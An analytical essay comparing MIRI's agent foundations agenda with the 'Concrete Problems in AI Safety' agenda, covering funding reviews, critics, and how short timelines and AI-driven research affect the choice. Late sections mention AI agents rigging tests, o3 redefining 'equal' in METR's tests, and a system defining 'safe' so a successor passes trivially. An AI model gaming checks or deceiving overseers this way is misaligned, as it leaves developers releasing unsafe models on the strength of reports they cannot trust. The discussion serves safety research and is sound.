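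MIRI put the shutdown problem among the methods for unsupervised systems, but a solution would be most useful to people who supervise their systems. An agent that accepts shutdown acts on its own until someone intervenes, so accepting shutdown makes it safer only if somebody is watching and knows when to shut it down.

### Either group can follow either rule

It is tempting to match the two groups of methods with the two rules for choosing where to start. Human feedback is now routine, while the shutdown problem began with theorems, so methods that reduce autonomy can look like the practical choice and methods that preserve it like the theoretical one. Examples of all four combinations are easy to find:

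| | Suits the applicability rule | Suits the least-understood rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduces autonomy** | Teaching a program to balance a pole while showing it the reward on 10% of attempts | Working out what a system must report so that an overseer can detect faults nobody anticipated |
| **Preserves autonomy** | Training an agent to avoid breaking vases in a simulated room | Giving a system a goal that a virtual world could not satisfy |

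The agendas also combine problems of human oversight with problems of making autonomous systems safer. Amodei and colleagues, who followed the applicability rule, included both scalable oversight and side effects. MIRI's 2014 agenda covered both systems that ask about ambiguous cases and systems that limit their own impact. A researcher who decides that advanced AI must be able to work unsupervised has therefore narrowed the kind of solution to look for, but must still choose between an experiment that could begin now and a question that nobody can yet state properly.

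That choice can also change while the problem stays the same. In 2016, shutdown was mainly a subject for mathematical models of ideal agents, and anyone working on it was closer to following the rule of starting from what is least understood. Ten years later, a researcher can test a language model's response to a shutdown notice in an afternoon. Taylor and colleagues had proposed a similar step for mild optimisation, using video games with deliberate glitches to test which agents can score well without exploiting them.

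## How researchers, funders and critics received each agenda

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI but found its research unusually hard to evaluate, so it organised an extensive review. The review covered only the agent foundations agenda, because MIRI had done very little work on its machine-learning agenda by then.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months, all on highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with how a computer system can reason about systems like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to learn what an extra researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors.

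Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers of MIRI's work. Its four technical advisors, Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, also wrote reviews, and two of them read each of the first four papers. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer.

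Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking to its advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would produce substantially more.

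The advisors generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for safety, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if, within 20 years, people used deep learning to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but it recommended $500,000 for one year. It gave several reasons for still making a grant: its assessment might be wrong, the field needed people who looked for ways standard approaches could fail, and MIRI had been early to explain the alignment problem. Part of the money also compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. The grant is therefore weak evidence of how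 Open Philanthropy valued the theorems themselves.

### How much the reviewers agreed

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows more disagreement than the summary suggests. The best-received paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that version safe. Each new version must check its successor in the same way. Because of Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof, the program can't simply rely on the proofs of a successor that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that handles any chosen number of generations, but each generation requires a stronger mathematical assumption.

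The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One advisor thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited" about it as safety research. The advisor expected AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb, using logic where it helped, and so doubted that the problem would ever arise.

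Two outside reviewers disagreed about how hard it would be to reproduce a paper on predicting the results of long computations when the answers arrive later and later. One thought an expert could reproduce the main ideas in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The first listed earlier research that already allowed for unlimited delays, while the second knew of no other paper on the subject. Their disagreement suggests that a single review is weak evidence of how hard a result was to obtain.

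MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published the forecasts he had sent in advance:

| Paper's subject | Soares's forecast for outside reviews (bad / middling / good) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that check their successors | 25% / 65% / 10% | The outside reviewer called it an important milestone |
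| Probabilities that respect logical relations | 20% / 60% / 20% | One outside reviewer found it not particularly interesting, the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| Predictions with growing delays | 35% / 57% / 8% | Both outside reviewers were critical |
| Good approximations to answers that are too costly to compute | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

Soares correctly predicted the general reaction but gave the most successful paper only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, yet one reviewer found gaps in the main proof of the paper about delays. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

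MIRI predicted a cool reception whether or not its research was good. If that was right, an unimpressed review is only weak evidence that the research is poor. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed by poor research 95% of the time and by good research of this unusual kind 80% of the time. Someone who initially thought the research equally likely to be good or poor should then raise the chance that it is poor from 50% to about 54% after one unimpressed review (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). But a group doing mediocre work could make the same prediction and be right, so the prediction's success doesn't count in MIRI's favour.

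Soares also thought that reading the papers separately hid their point. He agreed that neither the paper about delays nor the one about logical relations was compelling alone. One described how to learn from patterns in mathematical facts, and the other how to respect logical connections between them. The simple methods for doing each conflicted, and MIRI arrived at logical induction by trying to reconcile them. In its 2016 fundraising discussion, MIRI added that Open Philanthropy had left out the only submission written mainly for academic readers. Soares had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a good review.

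Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to asking how hard a result was to obtain. In comments written before the review, he predicted that the techniques people could use in a safe AI would have cores so simple that a reviewer would think they could have invented them. He saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject. Past ideas such as Shannon's outline of perfect chess support his view, since they look simple once stated. But many unimportant ideas are also simple, so anyone who discounts difficulty needs another sign of value, such as other researchers using the idea.

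All four advisors had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so they had already publicly backed a different place to start. Their reviews are still valuable because few people knew the subject better. Christiano, who had thought about it longest, tended to be the most favourable. But the advisors' doubts about relevance partly repeat the premise of their own agenda, that researchers can learn about advanced AI from systems like those they already have.

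One advisor cited double Q-learning as an example of better research and wanted more work like it. Q-learning, a popular method of reinforcement learning, tends to overestimate how good situations are. Double Q-learning corrects for this, and it also improved the performance of modern systems. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but thought the existing machine learning community could do it without MIRI. They disagreed about which problems a small safety organisation should choose, and a review of individual papers could not settle that.

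### The 2017 grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended another grant to MIRI, of $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the previous grant and close to the amount Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016.

The main new evidence was a single, very positive review of logical induction by an anonymous machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. The machine learning community generally regarded this researcher as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher so excited about MIRI's technical work. By then it had also made several other AI safety grants, and it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

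Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions, but it now had a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for such a chance while expecting the research to fail, so the second grant does not show that Open Philanthropy had come to agree with the least-understood rule.

It is also hard to know how much weight to give one enthusiastic reviewer. This reviewer judged a more complete and important result than most of the 2016 reviewers did, so the difference in opinion may reflect better research. It may also reflect the reviewer's taste, since anyone who asks enough experts about an unusual project will probably find one who likes it. One commenter on MIRI's fundraising post had bet Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, $1,000 on whether Open Philanthropy's next evaluation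 would be more favourable. Shulman won and had the money sent to MIRI.

Dewey's advice about funding, also from 2017, shows why a grant's size is a poor guide to what a funder thinks of the research. Highly reliable agent design had few supporters, which made him think it was less likely to be useful and less likely to bring new people into AI safety. But it also meant that nobody else was likely to pay for the work, so a grant would make more difference. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep the research going until people knew more about its value, and he was more enthusiastic about funding other technical work. MIRI later closed its agent foundations team.

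### From few supporters to little promise

Dewey treated the lack of supporters as evidence against the research. His argument has three premises:

1. If highly reliable agent design were very promising, a reasonable number of AI researchers outside MIRI would strongly support it.
2. Very few of them do.
3. Social barriers and poor communication do not fully explain why.

The second premise was probably true, but it is harder to assess than it looks, because someone persuaded by the research may go to work for MIRI and then no longer count as an outsider.

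Dewey defended the first premise by arguing that AI researchers can recognise good basic science even when its style is unfamiliar, and that they would be interested in a theory that applied to systems like their own. The second point is more convincing, because machine learning researchers are well placed to notice a useful tool but might not recognise a good foundation for some other kind of AI. MIRI had also deliberately looked for problems that did not suit established methods, and Soares described its best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". If MIRI chose well by this standard, most outsiders would have had little reason to care about its problems at first.

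Dewey offered several kinds of evidence for the third premise. The reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of the work, which they would have been less likely to do if they were simply prejudiced or confused. His advisors had discussed the agenda with him at length. Other topics that MIRI had promoted were doing well, so its reputation had not kept people away from them. Researchers and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on how to specify values and keep systems open to correction, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the alignment problem a central theme of his work.

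This last comparison is the best evidence for the premise, but it does not rule out a communication problem specific to agent foundations. Soares admitted that he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the review. In his comments on the reviews, he wrote that choosing among agent foundations problems depends on mathematical intuitions that are very difficult to pass on. Without those intuitions, a person can understand what a paper proves and still not see why anyone would want to prove it.

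Dewey himself gave a counterexample to judging research by whether experts take it up. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed social dynamics and communication for this, and he saw that someone could explain AI researchers' response to highly reliable agent design the same way.

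He answered that he had independent grounds in the philosophical case. A very small number of philosophers had seriously evaluated the work and thought well of it, he knew of no good objections, and his own assessment was positive. He had nothing similar for highly reliable agent design. This reply is consistent, but it makes the number of supporters much less important, since a few careful readers had been enough to outweigh the indifference of a whole profession. By the same reasoning, the enthusiastic review of logical induction should weaken his argument, though one review cannot outweigh his advisors' doubts, which rested on far more discussion.

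If machine learning researchers see no use for a theory in their field, it probably has little use there at present, and Dewey also had technical reasons for thinking so. The researchers' indifference is much weaker evidence about whether the theory is correct or would help people design a different kind of AI.

### How the concrete problems spread

The concrete problems agenda reached laboratories easily, because its authors already worked in them or soon would. Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic. Researchers elsewhere also turned the problems into experiments, including Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2017 released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, small simulated worlds that included tests for side effects, safe exploration and distributional shift. However, when an agenda's authors go on to lead safety research at large companies, those companies' interest in its problems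 is not entirely independent evidence that the authors chose well.

AI safety also gained a small place in academic machine learning. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), Dean, Gilbert and colleagues reported that the subject still had no independent conference, but that workshops and panels on it had become regular events at three of the largest AI conferences. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified 2,874 (2.8%) as purely about safety. Including the 609 papers that mixed safety and ethics raises the share to 3.4%.

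These figures cannot show how much of the growth came from the 2016 paper. Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using keywords drawn partly from surveys organised around the five concrete problems. This method tends to favour research that fits the agenda. Their keywords also include "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem", so MIRI may have influenced some of the papers more than the 2016 paper did.

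Citations are an equally imperfect measure, because a critical paper adds as much to the count as an enthusiastic one. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, chose the 2016 paper because people cited it so often, and then argued that its categories left out much of what goes wrong in practice.

### Criticism from research on present harms

Raji and Dobbe compared three of the concrete problems with failures of real systems. For safe exploration, they used two fatal car crashes. One happened in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The human operator who was supposed to intervene had been looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior and warn them but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

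The other crash killed a Tesla driver in Florida in May 2016. The car's software did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, so it did not brake. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but relied on it too much to be ready. The investigators also found that monitoring contact with the steering wheel was an ineffective way to check the driver's attention. In both crashes, people did not use the safety mechanism they had.

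Raji and Dobbe chose a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson as their example for scalable oversight. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help, and when the project ended, no doctor had been confident enough to use it on patients. A different Watson project, which looked for patterns in genetic data, did better because the data were structured and consistent. Raji and Dobbe concluded that for some tasks the right decision is not to use machine learning, an option that researchers looking for better oversight methods can easily overlook.

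Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect challenges Amodei and colleagues' focus on unintended harm. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations, and a customer sued over the loss of privacy. The company benefited from better recommendations while its customers bore the risk. A penalty for side effects does not help if the people who set it are willing to accept the harm. Raji and Dobbe also pointed to harms that occur before a system acts, such as poor pay for the people who label disturbing images.

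A defender of the 2016 agenda could reply that it was never presented as covering every harm from AI. The Uber and Tesla crashes also began with the kind of technical failure that machine learning researchers study, and better perception might have prevented both. But the criticism is damaging in one respect, because supporters of the applicability rule valued contact with real systems, yet the agenda organised its problems around an imaginary cleaning robot. Raji and Dobbe wanted researchers to start with case studies of accidents and draw the categories from them. Anthropic's 2026 incidents support both approaches, since they required both an ordinary engineering mistake and reckless models.

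*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) continued this line of criticism in response to an international report on AI safety. Dean and colleagues had suggested an explanation for this technical framing. AI safety researchers tend to treat human values as something uncertain that a system can learn by watching people, which lets designers avoid deciding which values matter in a particular case. Researchers in fair machine learning start with standards that institutions already claim to follow, such as equal treatment, and try to express them in algorithms. Compared with this difference between fields, the dispute between MIRI and the concrete problems team looks like a disagreement within one field about whether to learn human preferences from more data or from better theory.

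Some critics object that the whole field takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It is a more serious objection to agent foundations, which had no immediate application, than to the concrete problems, which could also make current products safer. It also holds only if the same resources would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. That may be true of attention from politicians and journalists, but Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money set aside for the risks of advanced AI. Safety researchers complain in turn that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

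### How separate the two communities are

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller tested whether this disagreement appears in who works with whom. They selected 6,442 of 102,329 conference papers, keeping those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They labelled each author by the keywords in their papers, then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking co-authors.

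They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figures for each field show what this means. Safety specialists had 73.5% of their links with other safety specialists, and ethics specialists had 68.2% with their own colleagues. For every link between the fields, there were therefore 0.735 / 0.265 ≈ 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics. The share that stayed within a field is:

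(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

This matches the overall figure only because it leaves out everyone who had published on both subjects, who made up 51% of the network. The 83.1% therefore measures how specialists choose one another and does not cover the other half of the network. It is still well above the roughly 50% expected if specialists ignored each other's field.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the contact between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in any such network have a great many coauthors. Their measure of reach is better evidence of a gap, since 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five coauthorship steps, compared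 with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

Coauthorship is only one form of contact between the fields. Raji and Dobbe studied the concrete problems closely without collaborating with the people who proposed them, and a coauthor network would not record that. The network also cannot show why the fields are separate, since different training, employers and conferences could produce the same pattern without any hostility.

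### What machine learning researchers think of the risks

Surveys can reach people who have never written about safety, but most survey questions are about the dangers of AI rather than particular agendas. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. With only 25 participants, the study is better evidence of what positions exist than of how common they are. Someone could also share this worry and still think neither MIRI nor the concrete problems team had found a good way to address it.

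*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts had limited exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and those who knew least about them were also the least worried. Learning about the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read them. The survey fits both explanations, so it cannot show that sceptics would change their minds if they read more.

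The most useful evidence about recruitment comes from Vael Gates's interviews with 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. The researchers were divided on whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and whether such systems would resist shutdown. Some who disagreed with these claims expected ordinary testing to catch the problems, or thought normal progress in AI would solve them.

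Of the 55 researchers who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. The share among all 97 was probably lower, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or better incentives. Some of those who were not interested wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems. These answers support the argument that concrete, familiar problems attract researchers. The concrete problems agenda had offered specific questions about current systems six years earlier, but it had still not reached many researchers. About a quarter of those Gates interviewed had not heard of AI safety at all.

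## How short timelines and AI research labour change the choice

Recruiting researchers takes years, and so does their research. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein expected their work to help people design safe systems whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred. MIRI's machine-learning agenda allowed about 20 years. By late 2026, AI systems were doing part of the work of building better AI. This leaves less time for slow research, but AI systems may also do some of that research.

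### What a nearer date does to slow research

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two programmes. A theory programme needs 20 years, has a 10% chance of working, and would be worth 100 units of safety if it did. An experimental programme needs two years, has a 50% chance of working, and would be worth 10 units. With unlimited time, the theory is worth 10 units on average and the experiments 5, so the funder should choose the theory.

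Now suppose that advanced AI has a fixed chance *h* of arriving each year, and that research which finishes after it arrives is worth nothing. A programme that takes *T* years is then worth, on average:

chance of success × value × (1 − *h*)^*T*

| Yearly chance that advanced AI arrives | Even chance of arrival within | Theory | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 14 years | 3.6 | 4.5 |
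| 10% | 7 years | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.1 | 3.2 |

Between the 2% row and the 10% row, the theory loses more than four-fifths of its value and the experiments lose about a sixth. The two programmes are equally good when there is an even chance that advanced AI arrives within 18 years. These figures are invented, and a funder who thought the theory ten times as valuable would switch to the experiments only if they expected advanced AI much sooner. But the slower programme always loses a larger share of its value when advanced AI arrives sooner.

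The calculation counts against slow research, whether or not it is theoretical. It therefore affects the rule of starting with the least-understood problems, whose first premise is that these problems need the most time. That premise is a reason to start on them early if decades remain, but a reason to expect that nobody will finish if only a few years remain.

Short timelines also strengthen the case for the applicability rule by supporting its weakest premise, that lessons from current systems carry over to more capable ones. If advanced AI is three years away, it will probably resemble the models that researchers can already test, but they have much less reason to expect this if it is 30 years away.

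### How MIRI's priorities moved

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations and on getting the wider alignment field started. Between 2017 and 2020 it put most of its effort into new research directions that needed much more engineering. After these failed, it spent about two years looking for a better plan. In January 2024 it announced that its first priority would be policy, with the aim of getting governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It would support that aim by explaining the danger to a broad audience, and research would probably get a lower priority than policy or communication.

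Short timelines were part of the reason. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), though one said 52. A 50% chance of AGI within nine years corresponds to a constant yearly chance of about 7.4%. At that rate, the 20-year programme in the example keeps only about a fifth of its value.

Policy also looked more promising to MIRI just as research looked less so, because the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. One colleague there recorded a dissent from the change, arguing that research was still what MIRI could do better than others and that its research should include more experiments.

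In June 2024 MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separate group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but rejected both options.

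MIRI's decision to stop supporting agent foundations is harder to explain because MIRI was also campaigning for a halt, which would give slow research more time. A reader commenting on the announcement asked why MIRI would not sponsor research on problems that people would need to solve during a pause. Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still paid for some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. He thought it was better for the research to exist, though.

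In the earlier example, with a yearly chance of 10%, a ten-year halt starting now would raise the theory's value from 1.2 to 3.5, since only the last ten years of work would be at risk. The experiments would finish during the halt and be worth their full 5, so the theory would be worth more only if the halt lasted more than about 13 years. Soares and Yudkowsky had a further reason not to plan for research during a pause. They believed people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the enhanced researchers.

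MIRI's departure from the field reflects a forecast about AI, a judgement about politics, and doubts about the research itself. Someone could share the forecast without sharing the judgement or the doubts, so the departure is weaker evidence against foundations research than it seems.

### Who continues the work, and why they think it is not too late

MIRI still does a little alignment research in-house. It planned to spend about $2.3 million of its roughly $8 million budget for 2026 on research, mostly for governance work. After the team left, a supporter who was helping its members find a legal home proposed an umbrella organization for individual researchers. The members had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, and several people in the discussion thought it was better not to force one on them.

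Public money has also become available for mathematical work on AI safety, though not specifically for MIRI's old problems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aims to give quantitative guarantees about how AI systems will behave. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project, a fund with an initial £15 million, and invited theoretical computer scientists, among others, to apply.

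Alex Altair, who currently works on foundations, describes the research in *Agent foundations* as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Agents exist in the real world, but the methods for studying them are almost entirely mathematical, and researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Altair thinks this makes the research harder but still necessary. One critic compared the field to string theory because both study things that nobody can currently test and neither makes predictions about existing systems. This comparison repeats Dewey's worry about applicability. Short timelines make that worry more serious, because researchers take longer to discover that they have gone wrong when they can't run experiments.

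Vladimir Nesov answers the objection about time in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. The objection assumes that an unfinished theory is worthless. Nesov expects AI systems to take over much of alignment research, and argues that people can direct them to a line of research only if somebody has already made it clear enough to describe. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could serve as instructions, and without it people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. On this view, a researcher with only a few years should make as much partial progress as possible on the questions furthest from practical use.

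Suppose that, in the example, people need only five years to bring the theory to the point where AI can finish it. If advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, there is a 59% chance that it has not arrived by then, which raises the theory's value from 1.2 to 5.9. We still have to multiply this value by the chance that AI systems finish the work in time and that people can trust the result. The theory beats the experiments only if that chance is at least 69%.

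A commenter on Nesov's post accepted that half a paper on decision theory is better than none, but estimated that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. The commenter's main point was that deep theory takes time away from work on existing models or on policy. Flawed theory could also send AI researchers in the wrong direction. People who have spent years on a subject also have an obvious motive to find a new reason to work on it.

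The last point is a fair warning, but it does not count against the argument itself. The opportunity cost objection is stronger. It depends on how much research AI can do and which parts of it people can safely hand over, and Nesov assumes answers to both.

### Testing the 2014 criterion against present AI

Soares and Fallenstein focused on problems that people could not safely leave to AI, but they did not rule out delegation. They thought that early smarter-than-human systems might design safer successors, if people could trust the research enough. Human effort should therefore go first to what people must understand to build a minimal reliable system. Their criterion for delegating a problem is whether the AI has a reason to deceive the people it works for, and whether those people know exactly what they are asking it to do.

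OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how the company's own agents handled research tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

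The averages combine very different results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

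At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, so this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's. It is also based partly on Claude's own ratings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR's guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. AI did this mostly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

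METR had no controlled experiment, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, both companies' figures indicate that AI now does a substantial amount of engineering for AI research. Soares and Fallenstein had expected people to be able to delegate this kind of work.

None of these figures measures safety research. The 2014 criterion implies that it will be harder to hand over to AI, and the evidence on cheating supports this. An agent that rewrites a scoring function to get a high mark may do the same to a test of whether a new model is honest. Somebody eventually notices when a program does not work, but if an agent rigs a safety test, the model passes and its developers release it.

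### Proofs that a computer can check

Research that produces formal proofs seems to escape this problem. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. A person who trusts the checker does not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, or even understand the proof. A checked proof is at least a partial exception to the 2014 warning about delegating to a system with incentives to deceive, because such a system cannot get an invalid step past a sound checker.

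In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Human readers have to search for mistakes like the sign error, but a proof checker finds them automatically, however long the proof is.

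Checking every proof matters more as results accumulate. If a theory rests on 20 results and each is 95% likely to be correct, there is only about a 36% chance that all of them are. Checking removes that source of doubt. It also makes an unreliable researcher useful. If an AI system has a 46% chance of proving a lemma on each independent try, five tries give a 95% chance of at least one valid proof, which the checker can identify. Without a checker, a person would have five arguments and no quick way to tell which ones to believe. Real attempts are not independent, since a system that fails to prove a lemma once will often fail again, but quick checking still makes failed attempts much less of a problem.

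AI arguably now strengthens the case for theory. Many problems in agent foundations require proving theorems, which AI systems have become very good at. Experiments on language models, by contrast, produce scores that models can manipulate and people can misread. A funder who rejected agent foundations in 2017 because the proofs would take too long has a reason to reconsider.

The main reply is that a proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions but does not check whether the definitions describe safety. For example, an AI system might prove that a cleaning robot will never break a vase, using a model of the room in which a vase breaks only when the robot touches it. Even if every step of the proof is valid, the real robot could still bump the table and make the vase fall.

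A dishonest system could exploit this gap. Much as o3 redefined "equal" in METR's tests, a system asked to prove that its successor is safe could choose a definition of "safe" that the successor meets trivially. The checker would accept the proof, so somebody has to read and understand the definition.

An AI prover can only help with a problem that someone has stated, and much of the difficulty in the subjects these agendas cover is in getting the definitions right. For example, the algebra behind a quantilizer takes a few lines, but the hard part is finding a distribution of actions that people can trust. Taylor doubted that anyone could even state mathematically the problem of giving an AI system goals about the world.

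Proving what follows from a proposed definition can help people judge it. Logical induction, for example, turned out to have extra properties that helped show it was a natural concept. AI systems could do this kind of testing much faster. They could derive hundreds of consequences from a proposed definition of safety, or search for a plan that satisfies the definition but still does damage, such as breaking a vase. People would then need to recognise the bad consequences, which is usually easier than getting the definition right at the start. They would still have to choose which properties are desirable, and a definition can pass every test they think of and still fail in a way they didn't anticipate.

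In 2014, a researcher on a poorly understood problem had to both state it and prove things about it, and few people could do either. If AI labour makes proving easy, most of the remaining human work is stating problems and judging definitions. This is close to the purpose Soares and Fallenstein gave for theory, which was to make sure people ask the right questions before they hand over a task.

### Whether the help arrives in time

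AI that speeds up safety research probably speeds up AI development as well. If both go twice as fast, a theory that needed 20 years takes 10, and advanced AI that was 10 years away arrives in 5, so the theory still comes too late. AI helps slow research finish in time only if it speeds up that research more than it speeds up AI development.

Proving theorems may be such a case, because it is a clearly defined task that needs no physical experiments or large training runs. There is no comparable evidence that AI has made people faster at finding the right definitions. METR's estimate of a near doubling applies to clearly defined tasks in building AI, so the best-documented speedup so far is in AI development rather than in safety research.

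The available time could also be very short. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra pointed out that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious. It states that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor without people, and that developing that ability is not inevitable but could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

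The fastest of these forecasts leave little time for Nesov's plan, which needs a period when AI systems can finish the theory but are not yet dangerous enough to make it necessary. Today's incomplete theories could be very useful if that period lasts several years, but if it lasts a few weeks, people may not have time to read the definitions. Fast progress leaves just as little time for experiments that take months to design and interpret, but many of those will have produced something usable by then.

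### Where the agendas of 2025 start

Recent agendas mostly begin with current systems, and some give short timelines as the reason. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, treats very capable AI by 2030 as plausible and assumes that it will come from methods like today's, so it concentrates on safety measures that developers could quickly add to their existing training methods. Shah and colleagues also assume that abilities will grow without large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort increase, so they expect tests on current models to be informative about the next ones.

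Their rule adds a deadline to the applicability rule. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked whether researchers could start experiments now. In the DeepMind agenda, Shah and colleagues also asked whether a company could put the results to use at short notice. They thought agent foundations and formal methods were worth investing in as longer-term bets that could provide more safety, but left them out of the company's main plan. This division is sensible for a developer that has to have something ready, but it works for the field as a whole only if someone else funds the longer-term bets.

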